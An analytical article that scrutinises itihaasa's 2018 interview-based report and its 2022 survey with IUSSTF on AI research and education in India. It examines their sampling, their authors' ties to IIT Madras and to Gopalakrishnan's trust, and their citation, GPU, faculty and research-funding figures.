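# Krishnan Narayanan and itihaasa's reports on AI research in India

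## Who made the reports, and how did they gather their evidence?

itihaasa Research and Digital is an Indian non-profit company that studies how technologies, and the businesses around them, develop in India. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder and former chief executive of the IT services company Infosys, founded itihaasa and chairs it. Krishnan Narayanan is its co-founder and president, and N. Dayasindhu its co-founder and chief executive. Its main project is a free app on the history of Indian computing since the 1950s. Since late 2018 it has also put out about 25 reports and shorter papers, on digital health, quantum technology, start-ups and much else.

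Two of the reports deal with India's capacity to research and teach AI. itihaasa Research and Digital's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018) draws on interviews with 25 researchers and on figures that others had compiled. The Indo-US Science and Technology Forum (IUSSTF), which the two governments set up in 2000 to promote scientific cooperation, produced *The AI & Data Science Workforce* (2022) jointly with itihaasa. The report's evidence on India comes mainly from a questionnaire to colleges, which drew 113 responses. Both studies are small, and it is easy to misread their percentages without knowing who answered.

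### The authors

Narayanan has a technology degree from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, a leading public engineering institute, and a management degree from XLRI Jamshedpur. He spent 13 years at Infosys, where he sat on the management council of Infosys Labs and ran a global programme with Microsoft. He also founded a water start-up. According to *Krishnan Narayanan*, a profile page at IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), he has co-written two books, one of them a history of Indian IT, and is now a PhD student there. Dayasindhu has a master's degree in physics from IIT Madras and a doctorate in management from IIM Bangalore, and worked at Infosys for a decade. Both men came to the subject from consulting and the study of industries, and neither biography mentions a career in AI research.

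The record only partly shows who wrote each report. The 2018 report's only byline is itihaasa. Gopalakrishnan signs the foreword, and the last page lists Dayasindhu and Narayanan as contacts for questions. Those two probably wrote the report, since they make up itihaasa's management team, but nothing in it confirms this.

The 2022 study is clearer about who did what, and Narayanan's own part looks smaller as a result. He signs the acknowledgement with Dayasindhu and Nandini Kannan, then IUSSTF's executive director. They credit a consultant, Sumit Kumar, with developing the questionnaire, reviewing the literature and analysing the answers. They also thank three IUSSTF staff members for working on the survey design and approaching colleges, and a fourth, Chaitali Bhattacharya, for "significant contributions in putting together the report". It is fair to attribute the study to itihaasa and IUSSTF,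 but there isn't enough evidence to attribute its findings to Narayanan personally.

### Twenty-five interviews

An appendix to the 2018 report lists the people itihaasa interviewed. It has 25 numbered entries and 26 names, because two people from Google India share an entry. Sorted by employer, the entries look like this:

| Employer | Entries |
|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Science (IISc), Bengaluru | 3 |
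| IIT Bombay (one shared with IIT Patna) | 3 |
| IIT Madras | 2 |
| IIIT Hyderabad | 2 |
| IIT Delhi and IIIT Delhi, taken together | 3 |
| IIT Kanpur, IIT Kharagpur | 1 each |
| Companies | 9 |
| Independent researcher | 1 |

Fifteen entries are for academics, all of whom worked at an IIT, an IIIT (an institute specialising in information technology) or IISc. The companies range from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM to small Indian firms such as Videoken and Ati Motors.

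These counts matter because itihaasa reports most of its interview findings as percentages, without the number of people behind them. For instance, "more than 90%" of the academic researchers considered good publications and the resulting citations the most important measures of impact, and "over 90%" had taken money or consulting work from private industry. Since 13 out of 15 is only 87%, each phrase must mean 14 or 15 people, probably 14. One professor answering differently would have changed either figure by almost seven percentage points. Among all 25 entries, the "less than 10%" with an active project involving neuroscience means two people at most.

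Some of the categories are also broad. itihaasa counted about 90% of the interviewees as having "collaborated" with industry, but this included past collaborations and preliminary discussions as well as current work. The question's meaning is unclear for the ten interviewees who were not academics, since most of them already worked in industry.

In the report, itihaasa does not explain how it chose these people, list its questions or date the interviews. Only one question can be identified from the text, which is whether automation through AI would cause a significant loss of jobs. Others probably came from a template shared with *Landscape of Brain Research in India* (2018), which itihaasa published the same month. The two reports follow nearly the same outline, and the AI report compares the two groups of researchers on industry ties and on work that joins the two fields. Individual remarks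 are anonymous ("one researcher indicated"), so readers cannot tell whether a complaint about travel money or air-conditioning came from an IIT or from an institution with fewer resources.

There is still a decent argument for the sample. itihaasa estimated that India had only 50 to 75 principal investigators in AI, meaning researchers who lead a group and set its programme. If that is right, the 15 academics alone made up between a fifth and a third of them, which is a large share for an interview study. But the estimate came largely from the same interviews, and people at the leading institutes are better at judging how many peers they have at other leading institutes than at judging who is working elsewhere. As a check, itihaasa cited Machine Learning India, a volunteer-run directory that listed 41 faculty members. That is the right order of magnitude, though the directory may well miss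 the same people.

Nobody listed in the appendix worked at a state university, a private college or one of the National Institutes of Technology. Nobody came from the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, which itihaasa counts among the top places for AI research, or from the government laboratories that appear in its history of the field. The list also shows no PhD students and nobody then working abroad. Yet one of the report's main themes is that good students avoid Indian doctorates or leave the country, and it relies on what professors and company researchers believed about their reasons. The interviews are good evidence of what established researchers at well-supported institutes found difficult in 2018, but much weaker evidence about everyone else, so a finding such as "adequate" research funding needs particular care.

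The rest of the report's numbers do not depend on the interviews, though their sources have faults of their own. The international comparison of papers and citations uses Scimago, a public ranking of countries and journals, for 2013 to 2017. A second ranking comes from an outside analysis of the Scopus database and of preprints for 2010 to 2016. For the number of people with AI doctorates, itihaasa used the *Global AI Talent Report 2018*, whose compilers had searched LinkedIn profiles, and warned that this was "just one estimate".

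### The questionnaire of 2022

For the second, broader study, IUSSTF and itihaasa worked with the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists, and with the National Programme on Technology Enhanced Learning (NPTEL), which offers online courses. They sent the questionnaire to members of ACM chapters, NPTEL's local chapters and institutions that had held IUSSTF grants. They asked each department, school or centre to answer for itself, preferably through its head, in 15 to 20 minutes. The questions covered degrees, the courses within them, staff, equipment and partnerships.

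The 113 responses came from 105 different institutions, though the foreword mistakenly gives the number of institutions as 113. Sixty-nine respondents already offered a programme in AI or data science, 32 planned to, and 11 had no such plans, which leaves one unaccounted for. Most of the later results cover the 69 with programmes, and some cover far fewer because respondents could skip questions.

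IUSSTF and itihaasa call the study exploratory and accept that some of its conclusions may not generalise. That caution is right, and not only because of the sample's size. They do not say how many invitations they sent, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Participation was voluntary, and the invitations went through networks of institutions that already had some link to computing, online teaching or Indo-US research. Departments with an AI degree also had more to report than those without. The finding that 62% of respondents offered such programmes therefore very likely overstates the share of Indian colleges that did.

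An annex lists the 69 units that agreed to be named, which are not necessarily the same 69 that had programmes. By a count of the names, 26 belong to IITs, IIITs or IISc, the families of institutes that supplied every academic in 2018. The others include National Institutes of Technology, private engineering colleges, a women's college in Tamil Nadu and the Kargil campus of the University of Ladakh, so the reach was broader than in 2018. IIT Madras and IIT Bombay are missing from the annex but may still have taken part, since the text mentions "the five original IITs", a group that includes both, when describing patterns among participating institutions.

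In the questionnaire, respondents also rated each of ten factors as affecting their programmes greatly, to some extent, or not at all. A factor's net score is the percentage who chose either of the first two options minus the percentage who chose the third. The highest score among existing programmes was 68, for the availability of good datasets. If all 69 answered, that means 58 (84%) said the factor affected them and 11 (16%) said it did not.

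Since the three answers add up to 100%, the formula simplifies:

net score = 100 − 2 × (percentage answering "not at all")

The score treats "greatly" and "to some extent" as the same answer, so a minor problem that nearly everyone notices can outrank one that severely affects half the departments. It also doubles small gaps. The second-place factor scored 62, six points below the first, but two respondents changing their answers would account for that difference. Only 27 colleges still planning a programme answered, so one changed answer in that group moves the score by more than seven points. The order of the top few factors is therefore unreliable.

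The question, how far each factor would "affect/ pose a challenge to" a programme, was also ambiguous, because a factor can affect a programme without posing a challenge to it. A department whose graduates find jobs easily could truthfully answer that employment opportunities affect it greatly, and its answer would then count as reporting a challenge.

The list of factors was also not independent of the earlier study. Interviewees in 2018 had raised five problems: students, computing, administrative bottlenecks, datasets, and researchers working in silos. All five reappear among the ten factors of 2022, some in almost identical words, and respondents could not add their own factors in that question. IUSSTF and itihaasa note that the top two challenges are "consistent with the findings" of 2018. The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because colleges were confirming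 that problems on a ready-made list applied to them. They also had a reason to confirm them, since the covering letter told them that the results would go to both governments and to funding agencies.

### How close the authors stood to their subjects

Gopalakrishnan, Dayasindhu and Narayanan all have degrees from IIT Madras, and Narayanan is a past president of its alumni association. Many of the 2018 report's examples of good practice also come from IIT Madras. Its model research centre is the institute's Robert Bosch Centre, its most detailed example of an incubator is the institute's own, and its example of Indian chip design is Shakti, a family of open-source processors from the same campus. These may well be good examples, but someone without the connection might have looked further afield.

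Shakti is the most delicate case because V. Kamakoti of IIT Madras, one of the 25 interviewees, led the project, according to The Hindu and IIT Madras (2025). itihaasa recommended that the government build up India's ability to design and make computing systems, and gave Shakti as the example. It put the cost of prototypes for the project's next stage at INR 250 million without giving a source. The passage on Shakti does not mention Kamakoti, who has since become director of IIT Madras. He also headed the government's 18-member task force on AI, according to Business Today's *Good funding can help us catch up with advanced AI world* (2018). The 2018 report cites that task force for its list of grand challenges and for a proposed national AI budget. The apparent agreement between a researcher, a project and a government body is therefore partly one man's view.

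Another interviewee, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, has written newspaper articles with Narayanan since 2024, according to CeRAI's list of publications. The collaboration came years after the interview, so it casts no doubt on it, but their articles are not independent confirmation of itihaasa's findings.

Among its examples of industry-funded research, the 2018 report lists INR 300 million from the Pratiksha Trust for three chairs in computational brain research at IIT Madras. It doesn't praise the gift or explain whose trust it is. Gopalakrishnan, itihaasa's chairman, founded the trust with his wife Sudha, according to IISc's *Pratiksha Trust Signs MoU with Indian Institute of Science* (2023). Analytics India Magazine describes a grant from him of INR 600 million for six such chairs, divided between IIT Madras and IISc. The trust had also supported IISc's Centre for Brain Research since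 2014, and in 2023 it promised the centre a further INR 4.5 billion over ten years. By then the centre's director was Y. Narahari, whom itihaasa had interviewed in 2018. Five of the 15 academics on itihaasa's interview list worked at IIT Madras or IISc.

Gopalakrishnan's influence is more likely to lie in the choice of subjects. It does not affect the publication counts, and there is no sign that anyone slanted an answer. The survey of AI research includes a chapter on neuroscience, which he funds, although it did not need one and almost none of the interviewees were active in that field. In his foreword, he also argues for more private and philanthropic money in science, and for changing the rules on corporate giving to allow it. He signed that foreword in 2018 only as chairman of itihaasa and co-founder of Infosys. In March 2026, he signed the foreword to itihaasa Research and Digital's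 *Brain Co-Processors* (2026), which describes another project that the trust supports, as both a trustee and itihaasa's founder.

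## How much AI research did India produce, and how did it compare with other countries?

By 2018 India was one of the world's largest producers of AI papers, but its papers received far fewer citations on average than those from most of the other countries in itihaasa's comparison. The figures come from Scimago, which classifies papers by the journal or proceedings that published them. For each country, itihaasa Research and Digital reported the number of citable documents (mainly articles, reviews and conference papers) from 2013 to 2017 and the number of citations to them. Dividing citations by documents, which itihaasa did not do, gives a rough measure of how much other researchers used the average paper.

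| Country | Citable documents | Citations | Citations per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37,918 | 117,927 | 3.11 |
| United States | 32,421 | 92,612 | 2.86 |
| India | 12,135 | 18,700 | 1.54 |
| Japan | 10,653 | 13,863 | 1.30 |
| United Kingdom | 9,958 | 34,836 | 3.50 |
| France | 6,815 | 16,781 | 2.46 |
| Canada | 5,293 | 19,186 | 3.62 |
| Singapore | 2,497 | 12,081 | 4.84 |

itihaasa ranked India third in the world for documents and fifth for citations. Apart from India, the table covers only the seven countries whose AI strategies the report had just described. India is third and fifth among these eight as well, but readers cannot check the world ranks against the table, since Germany, Spain and South Korea, for example, are missing from it. On citations per document India comes seventh of the eight.

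From the totals, itihaasa concluded that India "compared favourably" with France, Japan and Singapore on both documents and citations. The totals support this, but they depend heavily on how many papers a country publishes. France had 56% as many papers as India and 90% as many citations, so the average French paper was cited about 60% more often. The average paper from Singapore, a city-state of fewer than six million people, was cited more than three times as often as the average Indian one. Of the three countries, only Japan was behind India on every measure.

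The wording of the other comparisons is also misleading. According to itihaasa, the United States produced 2.7 times as many documents as India and "they were cited 5 times more often". Five is the ratio of total citations, but the wording suggests a ratio per paper, which is 1.9. The same wording understates the difference for Canada, whose papers itihaasa described as cited "slightly more (1.03)". The average Canadian paper drew 2.4 times as many citations as the average Indian one.

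Citations per document also has weaknesses. Papers collect citations over many years, so a country whose output is growing fast has newer papers and a lower average. This probably lowered India's figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain why the figures for Britain and Canada were more than twice as high. An average also hides the most heavily cited papers. itihaasa mentions a 2001 paper by S. S. Keerthi and colleagues on training support vector machines, a standard method of classifying data, which had 1,767 citations.

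Other rankings from the period also show that India published a lot. The analysis of Scopus and preprints cited in itihaasa's introduction put India fifth by number of documents for 2010 to 2016. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) ranks India fourth by publications but fifteenth by citations for 2010 to 2019. A country with so many papers would be unlikely to rank fifteenth by total citations, so the citation rank is probably for citations per paper. If so, it fits the last column of the table much better than it fits itihaasa's fifth place.

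### Who wrote the 12,135 papers?

itihaasa's estimate of 50 to 75 principal investigators is very hard to square with the Scimago count. If those people had led all of the work, each would have been responsible for 160 to 240 papers in five years, or one every 8 to 11 days. Allowing for joint work makes it worse, since a paper by two groups would count towards both leaders' totals.

If each group had instead published ten papers a year, a busy pace, 50 to 75 groups would have produced 2,500 to 3,750 papers, or between a fifth and a third of Scimago's total. The volunteer-run directory that itihaasa used as a check listed even fewer. It had 748 papers by Indian machine learning researchers, about 6% of Scimago's total, although it may have been far from complete.

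The estimate covers scientists whom other leading scientists recognised as running AI research programmes, while Scimago counts papers in AI journals and proceedings by anyone with an Indian address. That could include an engineering lecturer who had applied an existing method to photographs of crops. Most of the 12,135 papers must have come from outside the small group that included itihaasa's academic interviewees.

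*Assessing Research Impact in Indian Conference Proceedings* (2025), a study of conferences held in India, gives some idea of what many of those other papers may have been like. It covers all fields, not only AI, for the years 2019 to 2023. The average paper had 1.01 citations, and 64.5% of papers had none. Papers that Indian researchers wrote with foreign colleagues averaged 1.44 citations, against 0.97 for those with only Indian authors. Many of the papers were recent and would have gained citations later, so the figures are best read as a sign of how common uncited conference papers are.

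Foreign co-authors were also rare in Indian AI research. According to Suri, they appeared on 16% of India's AI papers from 2010 to 2019, the lowest share among the ten countries that published the most. By contrast, about three-quarters of itihaasa's interviewees worked with researchers at other institutions, as often abroad as in India. The first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of people, so they are not directly comparable, but the contrast is another reason to think that the interviewees were unlike the typical author of an Indian AI paper.

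### PhDs and conference papers

Many important AI results appear at a few selective conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, rather than in journals as in most sciences, so papers there are a better guide to leading research than total output. The 2018 report cites the *Global AI Talent Report 2018*, which found that researchers in India had about 44 papers at top conferences, compared with 206 for China and 3,017 for the United States. India ranked thirteenth. For every 100 American papers, India had 37 in Scimago's count but only one or two at these conferences.

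The same source put the number of people with AI doctorates at 386 in India, 413 in China and 9,010 in the United States. The Chinese figure is almost certainly far too low, because the compilers relied on LinkedIn, which far fewer professionals use in China than in India or the United States.

The LinkedIn count is hard to reconcile with another passage in the 2018 report, which puts the number of students graduating in AI each year at around 100 in India and 2,000 in China, apparently based on a single interviewee's account. At those rates, the 386 doctorates counted in India would represent about four years of graduates, which is plausible, but the 413 counted in China would represent less than three months.

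The interviewee's numbers are also rough. The same passage gives an estimate of 500 to 600 PhD students in the computer science departments of India's top 20 engineering universities. If a doctorate takes about five years, those departments would produce 100 to 120 PhDs a year in all of computer science, so the figure of 100 for AI may be too high unless other universities produced the rest. Either way, the LinkedIn figures are no evidence that India and China were close. The conference count should be more reliable, because conferences publish their authors' names and employers.

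### Output since 2018

Indian output has grown a lot since then. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at IISc, searched Web of Science for Indian papers with AI-related keywords. It found 869 for 2015, 2,869 for 2019 and 13,526 for 2024, a nearly sixteenfold rise in nine years. Growth was fastest between 2019 and 2022. Some of the growth may reflect fashion, because a keyword search also counts papers by researchers who have started to describe their work as AI.

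These figures are not comparable with Scimago's. The Centre counted about 5,200 papers in total from 2015 to 2018, less than half of Scimago's count for 2013 to 2017. Databases cover different publications and use different definitions of AI, so comparisons between countries or years are reliable only within one database.

The most recent international figures are in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford HAI, an institute at Stanford University. Stanford HAI used a third database, OpenAlex, and counted about 258,000 AI publications in English for 2024. China accounted for 17.8%, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. India, with very roughly 20,000 papers, is now second among the countries that Stanford HAI lists separately.

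India's lead over the United States is uncertain, though, because Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the publications. It says that this share jumped in 2024, probably because the data on authors' affiliations changed, and the shares of all the main producers fell at the same time. *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study* (D'Monte, 2025), a report on the previous edition, gives the 2023 shares as 23.2% for China, 15.2% for Europe and 9.2% for India. The American share fell by three percentage points to 7.3% in 2024, so it was probably above India's in 2023. India's share fell the least in proportion to its size. India may well have overtaken the United States, but the change in order could also be due to the missing data.

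Stanford HAI gives shares of citations only for China (20.6%), Europe (19.5%) and the United States (12.6%). The United States has a much higher share of citations than of papers, and its citation share hardly changed from the year before. Because this source gives no figure for India, it doesn't show whether India's low citation average from 2013 to 2017 has improved.

Stanford HAI also publishes a newer count by the data company Zeki, which identified 50,460 leading AI authors and inventors in India in 2025, compared with 220,520 in the United States and 48,520 in Germany. The data do not cover China. Of those in India, 18.5% held a PhD, compared with 42% in the United States. That is more than 9,000 PhD holders in India, about 24 times the 2018 LinkedIn figure, but much of the difference is probably due to method, because Zeki looks for people who have published research, data or models.

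### The institutions that publish the most

Private universities now produce a large part of this output. In the Centre for Society and Policy's data for 2015 to 2024, the ten private institutions with the most AI papers had a total of 10,727, while the top ten public institutions had 8,717. Five of the ten private entries are in Tamil Nadu: two campuses of the Vellore Institute of Technology (VIT), SRM, the Saveetha Institute and the Saveetha School of Engineering. The others include Thapar, BITS Pilani and Lovely Professional University. The ten public institutions are six IITs, IISc, Jadavpur University, the National Institute of Technology in Rourkela and Delhi Technological University.

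The private lead may be smaller than it looks. The Saveetha School of Engineering is part of the Saveetha Institute, so the total may count some papers twice. The total also counts a paper once for each institution its authors belong to, as the Centre points out. But *Mapping India's AI ecosystem* (Cavaglioni, 2026), a different analysis, gives private universities at least as much prominence. The five key research organisations it names for 2023 to 2025 are all private: SRM, Saveetha, Chitkara, VIT and Koneru Lakshmaiah.

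Of the 20 entries on the Centre's two lists, itihaasa had interviewed people from only five, all public institutions. Its own list of top universities, based partly on publication counts for 2010 to 2016, also left out SRM and VIT. That list may have been fair at the time, since about 86% of the papers in the Centre's data date from 2020 or later, and the Centre's ranking therefore mostly reflects work published after itihaasa's 2018 report. But anyone using the report as a guide to Indian AI research today would miss many of the biggest producers.

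It is less certain whether those producers are also doing influential work. The Centre counted how many of each institution's papers were among the 10% most cited, and VIT Vellore, SRM, Saveetha and Thapar did well alongside the older IITs. It concluded that they "combine high volume with high impact". However, an institution with thousands of papers will usually have many in the top tenth even if its average is ordinary. The share of its papers in the top tenth would be a better test. IIT Indore and the National Institute of Technology in Patna are more impressive, because they ranked strongly for highly cited papers without being among the largest producers.

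### India at the top conferences

India's share of leading research remains far below its share of all papers. India had 1.4% of the papers at ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2023 and ranked fourteenth, while the United States had 30.4% and China 22.8%. These figures come from a study by the start-up accelerator Change Engine, reported in Outlook Business' *India Ranks 14th in the World, Below USA, China in AI Research*.

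That is between four and five Indian papers for every 100 American ones, up from one or two in the count that itihaasa used. Relative to China, India fell from 21 papers per 100 to six. The two studies may have covered different conferences and counted papers differently, so the exact changes mean little, but China's advance is too large for those differences to explain fully.

Analyses of more recent conferences give no sign that India has joined the leaders. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and, outside the United States and China, singled out universities in Abu Dhabi, Singapore and South Korea. *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) names seven countries as the main contributors to ICLR, another leading conference. India is not one of them, though the database used had only 504 of the papers.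 The South China Morning Post reported that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions at ICLR 2026. None of the three gives a number for India, so the 1.4% for 2018 to 2023 is still the most useful figure.

Stanford HAI credited India with four of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, the fewest of the ten places in its chart. The United States had 46, China 41 and Singapore six. Each publication counted for every country that had an author on it.

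## What did researchers and colleges say they lacked?

The researchers itihaasa Research and Digital interviewed for its 2018 report agreed that India needed more research students. They also complained about computing, travel money and the quality of Indian data. The colleges surveyed for the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum's *The AI & Data Science Workforce* (2022) reported problems with data and computing more often than with students. Those that had not yet started an AI programme most often said they lacked industry partners and teachers.

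Much of this contrast probably arises because the 2018 interviewees led research groups or worked in companies, while most of the 2022 respondents taught undergraduates. Of the 69 departments with programmes, 55 offered Bachelor's degrees, 39 Master's degrees and 40 PhDs. The table gives each factor's net score (the percentage affected minus the percentage not affected).

| Factor | Existing programmes (69) | Planned programmes (27) | Listed as an obstacle in 2018 |
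|---|---|---|---|
| Good datasets | 68 | 41 | Yes |
| Computing and software | 62 | 49 | Yes |
| Collaboration with industry | 60 | 78 | No |
| International collaboration | 53 | 33 | No |
| Collaboration with other departments | 44 | 19 | Yes, as "siloed" research |
| Students interested in research | 42 | 33 | Yes |
| Faculty for teaching and supervision | 42 | 63 | No |
| Jobs for graduates | 36 | 26 | No |
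| Internships | 34 | 33 | No |
| Resources and administrative bottlenecks | 34 | 47 | Yes |

Of the five obstacles from 2018, only datasets and computing scored highly among existing programmes. Research students tied for sixth place, and administrative bottlenecks tied for last. But even a score of 34 means that about two-thirds of departments felt some effect.

### Students and teachers

According to itihaasa's interviewees, an AI laboratory needs five or six PhD students to sustain its projects, and the leading foreign laboratories have tens. If each of India's estimated 50 to 75 principal investigators had run one such laboratory, they would have needed between 250 and 450 students, or between 40% and 90% of the estimated 500 to 600 computer science PhD students at the top 20 engineering universities. The reported shortage is therefore plausible.

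The interviewees said India had too few PhDs and too few faculty, and that each shortage worsened the other. Professors can supervise only so many students, and they must themselves have PhDs. Most doctoral candidates come from Master's programmes, but many good Master's students did not want a doctorate or preferred to do one abroad. When they left, promising projects often stopped, and the laboratory lost what they had learned. India also struggled to attract postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the daily work in foreign laboratories, because the fellowships paid little and many new Indian PhDs wanted experience in another country.

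The 2022 answers fit this account. When departments ranked four kinds of career by their students' preferences, 71% put technology companies first, and research came well behind. But IUSSTF and itihaasa did not survey the students themselves. The question also covered undergraduates and postgraduates together. Most undergraduates anywhere take a job rather than start a research career, so the result does not show that Indian students are unusually reluctant to do research.

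The most quoted result about teachers is that only 29% of departments estimated that more than half their faculty had expertise in AI or data science. IUSSTF and itihaasa called this a dearth and "a major concern". The figure is weak evidence of a dearth, because it reflects how specialised a department is as much as how many experts it has. A computer science department with 15 AI specialists among its 40 staff would fall short of half, while a new AI department with three specialists among five would exceed it. Department sizes did vary this widely, with a third having ten or fewer faculty members and 35% having more than 30.

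The ratings of faculty problems are better evidence. About 71% of existing programmes said the quantity and quality of faculty affected them, and about 81% of planned ones said it limited them. IUSSTF and itihaasa also wrote that the shortage was outside IISc, the IITs "and a few others". That is plausible, but they published no breakdown by type of institution.

In August 2022, IUSSTF and itihaasa held a workshop with IISc in Bengaluru for Indian and American academics and people from industry. One group reported that competent faculty were hard to find and that PhD students were "dwindling in numbers", according to *Breakout Sessions*, IISc's summary of the discussions, which includes no figures for either claim.

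Gaps in the courses may be another sign of a shortage of specialists. Among Bachelor's programmes, 47% offered no course on multi-agent systems (several AI programs acting together or against each other), 37% offered none on how people interact with computers, and 29% offered none on robotics. IUSSTF and itihaasa blamed these gaps on a lack of faculty with the right expertise and suggested online courses, which 71% of departments already offered in some form.

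New programmes were nevertheless spreading quickly. Twenty-nine departments offered a Bachelor's degree in AI alone, and 13 of them were dedicated AI departments. Private engineering colleges and the newer public institutes had been the most willing to set up these degrees. The questionnaire also included a question about enrolment in each programme, but the report omits the results and gives no estimate of how many AI graduates India was producing.

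### Computing and data

itihaasa estimated in 2018 that each of the older IITs had between 70 and 100 GPUs, the chips most used to train AI models, and that IIIT Hyderabad had more than 100. For comparison, it cited Canada's national AI infrastructure, which had more than 3,000. That sets single institutes against a whole country's shared facility, which exaggerates the gap. But if "the older IITs" means the five original ones, they and IIIT Hyderabad together had roughly 450 to 600 GPUs, still no more than about a fifth of Canada's total. The interviewees also told of company researchers using close to 800 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, for one paper. itihaasa itself called that evidence anecdotal.

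One interviewee estimated that a typical laboratory needs 50 to 60 GPUs, so all the GPUs an older IIT owned would have equipped only one or two laboratories. The interviewee put the cost of equipping a laboratory at INR 10.8 to 14.4 million, assuming that a system with eight of the cheapest GPUs costs INR 1.8 million. The lower figure covers only six systems, or 48 GPUs. Reaching 50 would take a seventh system and raise the cost to INR 12.6 million.

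GPU clusters also need constant cooling, and one researcher reported that the air-conditioning in university computer centres often failed. Without reliable computing, researchers could not run the large experiments that some problems require. According to itihaasa, company researchers dominated the leading journals and conferences on those problems.

Part of the problem with data was its quality. The Indian government already had an open data portal, but departments collected different information under the same heading, or the same information under different headings. Some of the data was unreliable, and little of it had been properly anonymised. Foreign data was not always a substitute. In one example from the interviews, a vision system that worked at about 80% efficiency in Western traffic might work at only 40% on Indian roads. itihaasa gave no test results for these figures, so they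 are best read as an illustration.

By 2022, datasets had the highest score among existing programmes. One reason may be that 75% of departments required students to do a project with real data, so they would notice a shortage. Participants at the Bengaluru workshop also asked for clean, locally relevant data and a safe way for universities, companies and the government to share it.

Colleges still planning a programme ranked their needs differently, putting industry collaboration first and faculty second. The most likely explanation is that a college must find teachers before it can open a course, but discovers the limits of its data and machines only once students use them. Industry partners could help with several needs, since IUSSTF and itihaasa expected companies to provide data, internships and advice on the curriculum.

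However, the two groups answered different questions, although the text of the report says they answered the same one. Planners rated how far each factor would "limit your ability to offer" a programme, not how far it affected or challenged one. Poor datasets can make a course worse without stopping a college from offering it, so the wording of the planners' question would by itself move datasets down the list and faculty up.

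The differences also amount to only a few colleges. Datasets affected 84% of existing programmes and limited 70% of planned ones, but with only 27 colleges planning programmes, that gap could easily be due to chance. Computing and administrative bottlenecks scored 49 and 47 among these colleges, but they were almost certainly tied at 20 colleges out of 27 and differ only because of rounding. The survey is only weak evidence for the sensible idea that colleges need teachers first and equipment later.

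### Was research funding adequate?

itihaasa concluded in 2018 that AI researchers in Indian universities "seem to receive adequate funding support" from the government and industry. Just before that, it had listed their complaints about computing and travel, and had written that better funding could ease some of these problems.

Researchers complained about the rules on travel funding, which were a handicap because conferences matter so much in AI. One researcher said that a faculty member could spend at most INR 300,000 on international travel over three years, and a student INR 100,000 over five. The student's limit was then worth about US$1,400, hardly enough for more than one conference abroad. Another said that researchers had to request government travel money several months ahead, while conference travel often came up at shorter notice.

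The conclusion and the complaints could both be true if researchers had enough money for individual projects but too little for shared equipment, maintenance and travel. A professor with a company grant to build a translation system may be unable to pay for the institute's cooling. Companies covered some of these costs, and Google, IBM and Microsoft paid for researchers to attend conferences.

Even so, "adequate" can apply only to the people itihaasa interviewed. Nearly all the academics among them had worked for companies or taken money from them, while only about 25% of the neuroscientists in itihaasa's parallel study had collaborated with industry. The large grants it listed also went to five institutes that each employed at least one interviewee. Bosch planned to give IIT Madras about INR 40 million a year for five years, and the Infosys Foundation had given IIIT Delhi INR 240 million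 for an AI centre. Intel, IBM and Capillary Technologies supported work at IIIT Hyderabad, IIT Bombay and IIT Kharagpur. One year of the Bosch money would have paid for the GPUs of nearly three laboratories, but a lecturer at a state university had no such sponsor.

The 2022 survey could not show whether researchers lacked funding, because none of its ten factors was research funding. The closest factor, "Resources and administrative bottlenecks", combines money with paperwork. Notes from one group at the Bengaluru workshop describe funding for science and technology research as "abysmal", but the remark appears among suggestions on what industry needs and concerns science in general rather than AI.

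In his foreword to the 2018 report, Kris Gopalakrishnan wrote that India invested 0.8% of its GDP in research, compared with 2.7% in the United States and 4% in "countries like China and South Korea". He called for India to reach 3%.

Gopalakrishnan's figure for China is wrong. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2018* (2019) puts research and development at 2.15% of GDP in 2017 and 2.19% in 2018, little more than half his figure. He may have confused it with science's share of Chinese government spending, which was 4.31% in 2018, but the foreword cites no source. His other comparisons are closer. *Cross-National Comparisons of R&D Performance*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives 4.6% for South Korea and about 2.8% for the United States in 2017, and 0.6% for India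 using slightly older data.

By the official figures, China's share was about three and a half times India's, not five times. India still spent far less, so there is still a case for spending more, but a share of 3% would have put India well above China instead of closing only part of the gap.

Gopalakrishnan also said that research funding from the government was 0.6% of GDP and from private sources 0.2%, but official data suggest a more even split. Companies, including state-owned ones, carried out 44% of Indian research in 2015, and the government carried out 52%. These shares show who did the research rather than who paid for it, so they can't directly confirm or refute his figures.

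India has since passed the level he gave. India's Department of Science and Technology, in *Research & Development Statistics at a Glance 2025-26* (2026), reports research spending at a record 0.84% of GDP in 2023–24, up from 0.64% three years earlier. Private industry's share rose from 32.2% to 45.2%, the direction Gopalakrishnan wanted. China spent 2.58% in 2023, still far below 4%. These totals don't show how much went to AI. Vehicles and other transport made up 32.6% of India's industrial research in 2023–24, and information technology only 7.9%.

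### Silos and short projects

Some of the 2018 interviewees thought the way Indian universities were organised held AI back. itihaasa reported that an institution rarely had more than a couple of professors working on the same problem. The interviewees contrasted this with Germany, where a senior professor recruits several junior ones to the same laboratory. They also criticised Indian research as too theoretical, with too few people who build and test systems. AI needs both kinds of work, and a professor working alone is unlikely to have the skills for both.

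Most of the interviewees did have partners at other institutions, often because the country had so few principal investigators that the nearest expert on a given problem was in another city. They complained that they lacked teams within their own universities. Hiring more faculty would probably help more than urging the existing ones to collaborate.

The 2022 survey asked a slightly different question, about collaboration with other departments, which came fifth among existing programmes and last among planned ones. Mathematicians and statisticians took part in 65% of the AI programmes, while medical and agricultural departments each took part in 4%. IUSSTF and itihaasa were concerned that there were few joint programmes in health and agriculture, since both were national priorities. They also noted that a low figure was to be expected because many of the colleges surveyed specialised in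 engineering.

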